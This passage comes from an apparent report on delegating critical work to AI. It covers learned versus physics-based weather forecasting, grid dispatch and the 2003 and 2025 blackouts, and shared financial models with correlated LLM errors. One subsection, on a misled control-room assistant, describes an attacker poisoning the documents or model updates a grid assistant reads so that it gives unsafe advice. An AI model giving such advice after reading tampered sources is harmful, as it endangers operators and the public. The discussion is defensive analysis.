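The networks that lacked strong storms in only one ocean did better. Those trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the fully trained networks on 3 of 13 cyclones there, so they had learned something useful from storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness, but tested only FourCastNet. Their result suggests that today's models could miss a storm more violent than any on record, but not that they will miss every Category 5 storm, because the usual training data include such storms.

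### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used real records instead of deleting data to compare HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast at the time, with three learned models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a point on the map went beyond anything measured there in the same month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave could produce thousands.

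The learned models mostly did better than HRES on weather overall, but HRES beat all three on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as though the forecasts had a soft upper limit. The learned models also tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they shared training data, so a second learned model may be a poor check on the first.

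Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, replied in October that this comparison was unfair. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimize their average squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. If a town has an even chance of 30°C or 40°C, the best forecast by this measure is 35°C. A model trained this way will never predict 40°C for that town, even if its estimate of the odds is exactly right. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict 40°C.

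Ensembles avoid this problem, because half the forecasts can be 30°C and half 40°C. Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google's learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead. They also tested the physics-based ensemble with a routine statistical correction. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record happened and 0 if it didn't.

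| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| The same, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (GenCast) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (FGN) | 9–17% | 24% |

The statistical correction removed most of the complete misses, which means that much of the physics-based ensemble's problem was that its forecasts were too similar to one another. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and both learned ensembles still had better Brier scores than it did.

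Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to struggle with records too, because they use the same historical data. The reply's results for heat are strong evidence against this, but they cover a single year, and the reply leaves out cold and wind. It also defines records using only weather up to 2017, so a model trained on later years could already have had hotter days in its data. And a record for one place may be ordinary somewhere else. On 19 July 2022 London was hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble from three and a half days earlier, but such heat is common in southern Spain. A network trained on data from the whole world may be able to use examples from hotter places, much as FourCastNet could use storms from another ocean. It would have no such examples for a storm stronger than any in its data.

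### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

Results from 2025 show both strengths and weaknesses of learned models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned models, FGN and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on that year's tropical cyclones worldwide, measuring how much probability each ensemble gave to the places where a storm actually went. FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared, and GenCast on 78%. In an earlier test on 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, an older version of GenCast did better on 68%.

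Both learned models still underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble came closer. NOAA found the same pattern in the first version of AIGFS, which forecast tracks better but intensity worse, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. The difference makes sense because large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are common in the training data even when the storm is exceptional.

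The ERA5 training data understate the peak winds of cyclones, and storm strengths in both models' forecasts stayed close to ERA5 even after Google trained the models further on newer ECMWF data. The test stops at 2025, and Chalumeau and colleagues published it while the 2026 Atlantic season was still under way.

### How learned models depend on the older system

AIFS depends closely on ECMWF's physics-based system, as an upgrade to that system in May 2026 showed. The upgrade changed how the system handles the ocean, snow and sea ice, and it produced a more accurate analysis, which is the starting state for a forecast. But when ECMWF tried starting the existing AIFS from the new analysis, its errors in air temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% because the network had learned from the old one.

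Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the repair in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. They had five months of trial data from the new system, but extra training on these data alone didn't work well, because the network either fitted those months too closely or failed to learn the change. Mixing in older data worked better, and ECMWF launched the retrained AIFS on the same day as the upgrade. Even so, when they judged each version against its own analysis, Arctic temperature errors were up to 30% larger than before. When judged against actual measurements, the AIFS ensemble still generally beat the physics-based model in the Arctic.

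ECMWF caught the problem before launch because it runs both systems and could plan the two changes together. An outside user who started a learned model from ECMWF's analysis would have needed to make a similar check. ECMWF now thinks it highly probable that each major upgrade of the physics-based system will require a new AIFS, and in its presentation it calls the link a "hard dependency".

Other learned models also depend on data from the older systems. Kleist said much of the accuracy of NOAA's models comes from training on analysis data, which came mostly from those systems. The Google forecasts that Wessel and colleagues tested all started from ECMWF's analyses. According to ECMWF's *Anemoi*, many European weather services build their models with shared software and a shared catalogue of training data, which draws on ERA5 and other ECMWF products as well as direct observations. An error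 in one analysis may therefore affect learned models from three different makers, so the models are less independent as backups than they appear.

### Forecasting directly from observations

Researchers are trying to remove this dependence by training networks directly on observations. ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP learns from past measurements to predict future ones, without using an analysis. It can forecast wind in places where nobody has measured it, and it has predicted satellite readings of a rapid freeze in sea ice ten days ahead. ECMWF runs a prototype in real time.

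Learned models have not replaced the conventional analysis, the physics-based estimate of the atmosphere's current state from which forecasts start. ECMWF said in 2026 that independent learned systems were "not yet operationally proven", and that only the physics-based system could supply the full range of products at the detail users need. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* describes its joint work with 17 national weather services on learned forecasting, including alternatives to the conventional analysis. WeatherNext 3 can take in live satellite and other observations directly, but the Met Office doesn't say whether the model could work without a physics-based starting state.

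If this research succeeds, a weather service could have two forecasting systems that share only the observations. This would protect the service from an error in one system's analysis, but a satellite failure could still affect both.

### What closing the physics-based model would cost

The effects would depend on how much of the older system a government closed:

| What closes | What would still work | What would be lost |
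|---|---|---|
| The long physics-based forecasts | The analysis and the learned forecasts | Finer detail, a separate check on extremes, and half of any hybrid ensemble |
| One centre's whole physics-based system | Its learned model, if another centre supplies an analysis | Some accuracy until engineers retrain the model, and that centre's future training data |
| Every physics-based system | Only models that start directly from observations | All the learned models now in service at ECMWF and NOAA |

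Ending the physics-based model's long forecasts would do the least immediate damage. But the centre couldn't get rid of the model altogether, because the analysis needs a new short forecast from it every few hours. The centre would have to keep the code and the people who understand it, even though the public no longer saw the model's forecasts.

If the analysis also stopped, AIFS could only forecast from the last one produced. Three days later, a forecast for five days ahead would in effect be an eight-day forecast, with larger errors. Another centre's analysis might be used instead, but the May 2026 upgrade shows that a learned model can perform worse when given an unfamiliar analysis, even a good one.

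ECMWF and NOAA report how much computing and energy the two kinds of model use, but not how much money they cost. NOAA's single learned forecast uses 0.3% as much computing as its physics-based one, and its learned ensemble uses 9% as much as the physics-based ensemble. Apart from training and staff, running both kinds therefore takes few more resources than running the physics-based models alone. But ending the physics-based forecasts would save nearly all the computing used for forecasting, which makes them the obvious target for cuts. Zhang and colleagues call for funding and running both kinds of model. The later heat results weaken their argument about extremes, but the learned models would still need the analysis even if they forecast every extreme perfectly.

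For now, switching back to physics-based forecasts is easy. A forecaster can disregard the learned forecast of a particular storm, and ECMWF or NOAA could withdraw its learned models at the next run and keep issuing physics-based forecasts. The European and global flood services now use AIFS too, but they show it beside the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF has published AIFS, so other organisations could run it if ECMWF stopped, but they would still need an analysis of the current state of the atmosphere to start it. Switching back would be much harder for a centre that had closed its physics-based system, because it would have to find a supercomputer and people who still knew how to run the code.

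## Balancing and allocating electricity

No institution allocates energy for the whole world. The largest electricity systems cover a continent or part of one. One grid joins most of mainland Europe, and several companies each run a part of it. North America has three main grids with only a few small links between them.

Conventional software calculates which power plants should run and sends them instructions. Automatic switches protect the equipment, while people supervise the grid and handle emergencies. AI mostly supplies forecasts and advice. A grid in trouble can collapse in seconds, whereas a weather service that loses its AI model can wait a few hours for the next physics-based forecast.

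### Why supply must match demand

Power plants have to produce electricity almost at the moment people use it, because grids can store only a small part of it. The large generators on a grid all turn in step, which gives an alternating current of 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. If people use more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. In 2003, a sudden loss of 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, lowered the frequency of the eastern North American grid by about 0.03 cycles per second. A much larger drop can damage turbines, so automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers before the frequency falls that far.

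To balance the grid, operators forecast demand and schedule power plants for each hour of the next day. During each hour, software adjusts the output of some plants to follow small changes in demand.

### Choosing which plants run

"Dispatch" is the choice of how much electricity each plant produces. Suppose a town needs 120 MW. Plant A offers up to 100 MW at $20 per MWh, and its power reaches the town over two identical lines that can each carry 60 MW. Plant B, beside the town, offers up to 100 MW at $50 per MWh.

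| Plan | Plant A | Plant B | Cost per hour | If one line trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 100 MW | 20 MW | $3,000 | The other line must carry 100 MW, 40 MW over its limit |
| Safe | 60 MW | 60 MW | $4,200 | The other line carries 60 MW, which is its limit |

Grid operators have to choose a plan like the second one. Under the one-loss rule, which engineers call N-1, the grid must be able to lose any single line or plant without overloading the rest. An optimiser that ignores the rule looks $1,200 an hour better until a line trips. (The safe plan here covers only the loss of a line. Neither plant could supply 120 MW alone, so a real operator would need a third source as well.)

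An optimiser that accounts for failures can still undervalue the rule, because much of the rule's benefit may come from preventing rare, widespread blackouts. The safe plan costs about $10.5 million a year more than the cheapest one. Suppose a line trips once a year and, under the cheapest plan, this blacks out the town for four hours. At $10,000 for each MWh not supplied, the loss is $4.8 million, less than half of what the rule costs. If one trip in 500 also started a blackout costing $4 billion, the low estimate for the United States in 2003, the expected loss would rise by $8 million to $12.8 million a year, and the rule would be worth its cost. Large blackouts are too rare for anyone to measure such a small chance reliably. A system trained on a few ordinary years would probably not learn to follow the rule, so people have to impose it.

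Operators can recover some of the money if they can act quickly after a failure. If each line could carry 80 MW for 15 minutes, plant A could produce 80 MW and plant B 40 MW, at a total cost of $3,600 an hour. If one line tripped, operators would have 15 minutes to move 20 MW of production from A to B.

A real grid has far more possible failures. To reconstruct the 2003 blackout, investigators used a model of the eastern North American grid with 57,600 transmission lines and tested more than 800 possible failures. Testing the failure of every pair of lines would take about 1.7 billion calculations.

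### What AI does for grid operators

Forecasting is the simplest use of AI on the grid. Operators have to predict demand and the output of wind and solar plants, and they keep other plants ready in case the forecast is wrong. If an operator with 30,000 MW of demand could plan for an error of 4% instead of 5%, it would need 300 MW less in reserve. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents more accurate forecasts as one benefit of machine learning.

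The size of a reported gain depends on what the AI is compared with. Google reported in 2019 that a DeepMind model, which predicted the output of its wind farms 36 hours ahead, had raised the value of their electricity by about 20%. Google compared this with selling the power without any advance commitment, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the model was than an ordinary forecast.

Researchers also train neural networks to approximate the dispatch calculation. The network learns from thousands of cases that conventional software has already solved, then proposes a plan for a new case almost at once. The cheapest plan often uses a line right up to its limit, so even a small error may overload it. On a line carrying 60 MW, for example, a 2% error is 1.2 MW. One solution is to have conventional software check the network's plan, which takes less work than finding one.

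Connection studies are slower work. Engineers simulate how a proposed power plant would affect the grid before they let it connect. In April 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, announced that it would work with Google to develop AI tools for these studies. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier PJM paper, concluded from the company's trials that AI had enormous potential but would take time to realize it.

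Control-room assistants would work most closely with operators. ERCOT describes systems that give operators information and recommendations to help them decide faster, so these tools fall under the "informs" and "recommends" degrees of delegation. NREL, a US government laboratory, applies a language model to the grid in a project called eGridGPT. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, studied AI from the operators' point of view between 2022 and 2024, partly because operators face too much data and growing mental strain.

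The most ambitious tests of automatic control have taken place in simulation. In 2019, RTE, the French grid operator, started a competition series called "Learning to Run a Power Network". Entrants build software agents that run a simulated grid in five-minute steps, often by changing how lines connect inside substations. These changes can relieve an overloaded line without paying a more expensive plant to run. In the 2020 competition, one track had an opponent that disconnected lines, and another varied the amount of renewable power. A later edition rewarded agents for warning a human operator that they were about to fail. The results show that software can find useful switching actions that people might miss, but an agent that causes a blackout in simulation can start again without the consequences of a real one.

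NERC, the North American reliability organisation, has issued guidance on AI in real-time operations. The guidance is voluntary, but NERC's reliability standards are binding in the United States whatever software an operator uses.

### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some for four days. A stalled alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, was one of several failures that afternoon, and all the software involved was conventional.

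The first failure was at MISO, the regional organisation that was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy and its neighbours. MISO used a program to estimate the state of the whole grid from scattered measurements, so that staff could simulate what would happen if another line failed. At about 12:15 the program began giving bad results because it still counted a disconnected line as working. An analyst corrected this but forgot to switch the program back to running automatically every five minutes, and went to lunch.

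Somebody noticed the problem at about 14:40, but the program failed again because another line had tripped at 14:02. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service. The engineer kept trying to get a result assuming it was, until the operator called PJM at about 15:29 and learned that the line was out. MISO's tools were not fully back in automatic operation until 16:04.

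FirstEnergy's control room meanwhile had no working alarms. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had just tripped and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had received no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The company's computer staff had received automatic messages that the servers were failing, but didn't tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, but they didn't learn this until an operator told them at 15:42.

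Until 15:05 the grid still met the one-loss rule. In the investigators' simulations, it could have survived any of the failures they tested. Then three major lines touched overgrown trees, one after another:

| Time | Line | Load as a share of its emergency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. After the first failure, operators had at most 30 minutes under NERC's policy to make the grid safe against another, but nobody at FirstEnergy or MISO realised the line was out. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in power flows to relieve the third line. Such a cut normally takes effect after 30 to 60 minutes, but the line failed six minutes after the request.

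The only remaining way to prevent the blackout was probably to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody did this, and by 15:46 it may already have been too late. The loss of another major line just before 16:06 started a chain reaction that no person could have stopped. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers, but they didn't know they needed to. Their alarm system had failed, and it had no way to alert them to the failure. NERC noted that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to tell MISO when it lost such an important function. NERC's standards now require a separate monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor stops. The same precaution would make sense for an AI system that monitors the grid.

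### The blackout in Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 happened much faster, and its main problem was high voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European grid operators, calls it the first of its kind and the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years. The official 49-member investigation, led by experts from unaffected grid companies in Austria and Hungary, found several causes that acted together, and AI was not among them.

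Grid operators have to control voltage separately in each area, using reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields around equipment. Supplying reactive power raises voltage, and absorbing it lowers voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, while lightly loaded lines produce it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

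Late that morning, power and voltage began to swing back and forth on the European grid. Operators reduced Spain's exports to France and connected more lines in southern Spain, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) says these measures stopped the swings. They also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within the allowed range.

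Spain then had too little equipment that could bring the voltage down quickly. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. If such a plant halved its output, it also halved the reactive power it absorbed, just when the grid might need it to absorb more. Some conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required and faced no financial penalty for this.

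Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. The operators had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

The main events followed within 24 seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada |
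| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Protective devices disconnected the plants because the voltage was too high. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Some protection settings did not follow the rules or suit the grid's needs. The three groups in the table add up to 2,010 MW, but the total loss was larger because many small plants, including household solar panels, also disconnected.

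Automatic equipment in Spain and Portugal cut off customers as the frequency fell. This is the right response when there is too little generation, but it also reduces the power flowing through the lines, which can raise the voltage further. ENTSO-E found that the emergency plans worked as intended but could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage.

The official incident scale was also not designed for events as fast as the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) explains that Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain did not register one before the blackout.

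Operators in Ohio had about an hour in which better information could have changed the outcome. Operators in Spain could see the voltage rising, but they had no time to do much about it after the first plants disconnected. The briefing describes this as a voltage control problem, and ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, told reporters that renewables were not to blame, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). That seems fair, since wind and solar plants can help control voltage if their equipment and the rules allow it.

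More automation would have helped, but it didn't have to be AI. A switch that connects a reactor whenever the voltage passes a set level is simple, and engineers can test it thoroughly. Enlit reports that investigators found substantial reactor capacity available but unused while the voltage rose, and looked at ways to activate it automatically. A learned controller might have detected the danger earlier by combining many measurements, but it would have had no earlier European blackout of this kind to learn from. Digital Substation reports that there were too few fast sensors for investigators to reconstruct the swings fully. An AI system would have had the same gaps in its data.

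### A misled control-room assistant

AI could create problems of its own. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid assistant that gives a tired operator plausible but unsafe advice, which the operator accepts. The assistant reads engineering manuals, incident reports, notes on how the grid is connected and notices from suppliers. An attacker could cause such advice by changing any of these or tampering with a model update, without access to the grid's controls. The bad advice might also concern protection settings or the assumptions behind the dispatch plan, and then nothing would go wrong until the next fault. Other tools may then reuse the false information, and the operator and the supplier may disagree about who should fix it.

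In the example of the two plants, suppose one line is down for repairs but the assistant's notes list it as working. The assistant recommends 60 MW from each plant, which would normally be safe. The remaining line is already at its limit. If it trips, plant A loses its only connection to the town, and plant B can supply only 100 of the 120 MW.

MISO had a similar problem in 2003, without any attacker, when staff trusted a report that wrongly said a line was in service. A phone call to PJM settled the matter because PJM had its own information. Asking a second assistant does not give an operator that independent check if it reads the same notes as the first.

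Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the assistant gets only the permissions it needs, reaches other tools through a controlled channel, and must wait for a person's approval before acting. Operators also need a way to undo its actions. These limits can stop an assistant from acting alone, but a rushed operator could still approve its advice without checking it. A separate program that tests each proposed switching action against the one-loss rule could catch some bad advice, if it uses live measurements rather than the assistant's notes.

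### What people can override

Whether people can override a system depends on how much time they have:

| Time available | Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1 seconds | Disconnect a line with a short circuit | A protective relay |
| Seconds | Cut off customers when the frequency falls sharply | Automatic equipment with fixed settings |
| Seconds to minutes | Adjust plants to small changes in demand | Conventional control software |
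| Minutes | Switch equipment or order customers cut off | Operators |
| Up to about 30 minutes | Make the grid safe against the next failure | Operators, with software to help |
| Hours | Restart the grid after a blackout | Operators and power plant staff |

Relays, which are automatic protective switches, respond to measurements at a particular line or plant. They don't take instructions from the dispatch software, so they still protect the equipment if an optimiser produces a dangerous plan. It also means neither an optimiser nor an operator can stop them during a crisis.

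Relays helped spread both blackouts. In 2003 many responded to heavy loads as if they were short circuits and disconnected lines that had no fault. In 2025 they disconnected power plants that the grid needed to control the voltage. People can control such devices only beforehand, by choosing their settings and checking how they would work together. If an AI system took over any of these fast actions, people would have to limit it in advance in the same way.

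Operators can override slower decisions. They can reject a dispatch plan, order a plant to change its output or cut off part of a city. Cutting off customers is a hard decision because the damage is certain and the blackout it is meant to prevent might never have happened. After the 2003 blackout, investigators recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved rules. An operator who goes against an AI system's advice might need similar protection, especially if the system turns out to have been right.

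Removing today's AI tools would probably make forecasts worse and force operators to keep more plants in reserve, but the grid would keep running. The conventional control software is harder to do without, because people can't adjust hundreds of plants by hand every few seconds. But a grid can get through a short loss of it if neighbouring grids are still working and someone notices the failure. FirstEnergy lost its automatic generation control twice on the afternoon of the blackout, for about 14 minutes each time. It switched to a backup controller during the first failure, and investigators found no sign that either failure contributed to the blackout.

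### Restarting a dead grid

Most power plants need electricity to start, for pumps, fans and controls. After a total blackout, operators rely on a few plants that can start without outside power, called black-start plants. They use each one to supply a small area, start other plants and reconnect customers a few at a time. If they add too many customers at once, the frequency falls and the area goes dark again. When two areas are stable, operators match their frequency and voltage before joining them.

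Spain and Portugal used this method in April 2025, and Spain also drew on its connections to its neighbours. By 15:30, three hours after the blackout, Spain was running eight such areas and had partly reconnected to the rest of Europe, according to Power Peak Digest. Some of the first attempts failed, and some lines tripped repeatedly. Portugal restored its transmission grid at 00:22, almost 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain restored its own at 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

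Operators can't shut down a national grid to practice restarting it, so they rehearse on simulators and test black-start plants one at a time. In a test, staff isolate the plant from the grid and check whether it can start and supply a dead section of line. NERC's standards require yearly restart training for operators and a test of each black-start plant at least every three years. According to Digital Substation, the Iberian investigators also want compulsory tests every three years, and after any major change to a plant's voltage control or protection.

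If a black-start plant develops one hidden fault every ten years, as in the earlier example, the average chance that it won't start is about 15% with a test every three years and 5% with a yearly test. Operators therefore need several such plants, preferably of different types and in different places.

AI might help plan the order in which operators reconnect plants and customers, but it would have few real restarts to learn from. Demand is also unusually high when power returns, because refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners all switch on together. And if the AI runs in a distant data centre, the control room may not be able to reach it until the telephone and data networks have power again. Operators therefore need a written restart plan that works without AI, and enough practice to carry out the plan.

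## Financial analysis on shared models

Banks, insurers and fund managers estimate how much money they could lose, decide whom to lend to, and choose what to buy and sell. Thousands of firms make these judgements separately, whereas a single grid company balances the electricity supply for its region. When one firm is wrong, another can profit by taking the other side of the trade. This check on errors weakens if the firms rely on the same model, because they may all be wrong at once.

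Conventional software calculates most of the risk and carries out many trades. Machine learning helps score loan applications, and large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, summarise documents for analysts. People set the limits and make the larger decisions. On 1 April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed AI agents or other advanced AI in ways that would threaten the whole financial system, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

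### What firms delegate

| Task | What the software does | Usual degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk measurement | Calculates how much a portfolio could lose if, say, interest rates rose | Informs |
| Credit assessment | Estimates the chance that a borrower will not repay | Recommends on large loans, often acts alone on small ones |
| Research | Summarises company reports and news | Informs |
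| Trading | Splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market | Acts alone within limits set by people |

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, cite research in which AI credit scoring approved more loans for people whom banks had underserved, while fewer borrowers defaulted. But automation leaves less time to override a decision. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), observes that AI is increasingly moving trading and credit decisions into real time.

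### BlackRock's Aladdin

Firms shared a risk system long before modern AI. The investment company BlackRock has run Aladdin since 1988 and sells access to other investors, including some of its competitors. Aladdin records what each portfolio holds, estimates how its value would change in different conditions, and helps staff place trades. BlackRock names the fund manager Franklin Templeton and the Swiss insurer Helvetia among Aladdin's users.

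BlackRock's Aladdin handled about $11 trillion of assets in 2013, $21.6 trillion in 2020 and roughly $25 trillion by December 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Aladdin (BlackRock)*. BlackRock itself managed $14.0 trillion at the end of 2025. If all of that was on Aladdin, the other $11 trillion or so belonged to clients of other firms.

An error in such a system could affect many funds at once. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of bonds that would lose 7% of their value if interest rates rose by one percentage point. The software wrongly puts the loss at 5%. A manager who can accept a loss of $5 million thinks the fund is safe, but it could lose $7 million. If fifty funds use the same software, all fifty hold too many of these bonds, and if rates rose, they would all lose more than expected at the same time.

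Critics of Aladdin worry that so many investors see risk through one system. BlackRock's published terms suggest its answer is that Aladdin doesn't make their decisions. In the terms for its cash-management product, BlackRock tells users not to treat the technology as investment advice or recommendations. This is a fair reply to the claim that Aladdin directs $25 trillion, since two managers can look at the same figure and do opposite things. But it doesn't address the worry about the fifty bond funds, whose managers all decided for themselves using the same wrong number.

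The same terms allow BlackRock to change or discontinue any function they describe without notice. Large clients may negotiate better contracts, but a firm that relies on the standard terms needs its own record of what it owns and another way to calculate its risks. Leaving also becomes harder as more tools connect to the platform. In September 2026, Adroit Trading Technologies (2026) announced that clients it shares with Aladdin could use its trading tools from inside the platform.

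### How one firm's error becomes everyone's

Suppose ten firms hold the same bond, and each firm's model wrongly tells it to sell on 5% of trading days. The firms either use ten models whose errors are independent or share one model:

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistaken sales per day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Days with at least one mistaken sale | 40% | 5% |
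| Days when five or more firms sell by mistake | About 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 20 |

With independent models, half the firms would sell by mistake on the same day about once in 60 years, whereas all ten would do so about once a month with a shared model. A supervisor who inspected the firms one at a time would find the same 5% error rate in both cases and could not tell which case was more dangerous.

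Selling also changes the price, and the model reads the price. If one firm's sale lowers the price by 1%, ten sales lower it by 10%. Many risk models treat a falling price as a sign of greater risk, so they recommend selling more. Let f be the extra fall caused by the selling that follows each 1% fall. Then

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − f)

With f at 0.5, an initial 10% fall leads to another 5%, then 2.5% and so on, for a total of 20%. With f at 0.8, the total is 50%. If f is 1 or more, the fall has no limit in this calculation, and only buyers who use some other method can stop it.

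Shared errors also make prices less accurate on ordinary days. A market price is roughly an average of many people's estimates, and averaging removes errors that point in different directions. If n firms each have a typical error of 10% and any two firms' errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

10% × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

For ten firms with independent errors (r = 0), this is 3.2%. If the firms share one model (r = 1), it is still 10%, so the nine extra firms add nothing. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a well-designed market can produce sensible prices even from naive traders, but only if their errors are independent, and that learning agents running the same model may not meet this condition.

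### When a better model gives worse decisions

In these examples, the harm comes from an error the shared model makes on a particular day. Economists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, by analogy with a region that plants only one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shock and when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

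Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group, and they mention loan applicants as another case. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a single vendor. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best candidate left on its list. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either firm's own, but both firms would get the same list.

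If both firms buy the list, the second to choose gets the list's second choice, and the error that put the wrong person first may also have put the wrong person second. A firm with its own ranking takes a fresh look at whoever is left. These invented scores for the quality of each firm's hire show how the firms can end up worse off:

| | Firm B ranks for itself | Firm B buys the list |
|---|---|---|
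| Firm A ranks for itself | A 80, B 80 | A 78, B 84 |
| Firm A buys the list | A 84, B 78 | A 79, B 79 |

Firm A gains by buying the list whether firm B ranks candidates itself (84 instead of 80) or also buys the list (79 instead of 78), and the same is true for B. So both buy it and get 79, although each would have got 80 if neither had.

The proof requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than that list's second choice. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind. Then, for any accuracy the firms can reach on their own, there is some more accurate algorithm that both will choose even though it leaves them worse off overall. An algorithm that is accurate enough would still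 leave them better off.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the worst possible loss from monoculture in one type of hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The paper leaves open how much harm monoculture does in other models. Neither this model nor Kleinberg and Raghavan's includes prices that fall when everyone sells, so neither can rule out the danger to the ten firms that hold the same bond.

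### Do models from different makers make the same mistakes?

A bank might try to avoid monoculture by buying a second model from another company. This gives diverse redundancy only if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of LLMs. They took every pair of models, picked out the questions that both got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

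| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

After the researchers accounted for other features such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about 7 percentage points more often in the first ranking and 2 in the second. Changing suppliers therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern continues, two suppliers' best models could become worse checks on each other as both improve.

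In one pair, a Google model and a model from a company called Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. No public statement links the two models. A bank that used one to check the other would have seen almost no disagreement on those questions, even though both models were wrong.

Some of this agreement may come from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. In some cases the models agreed because the question was faulty. Faulty questions are unlikely to explain all the overlap Kim and colleagues found, since nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict.

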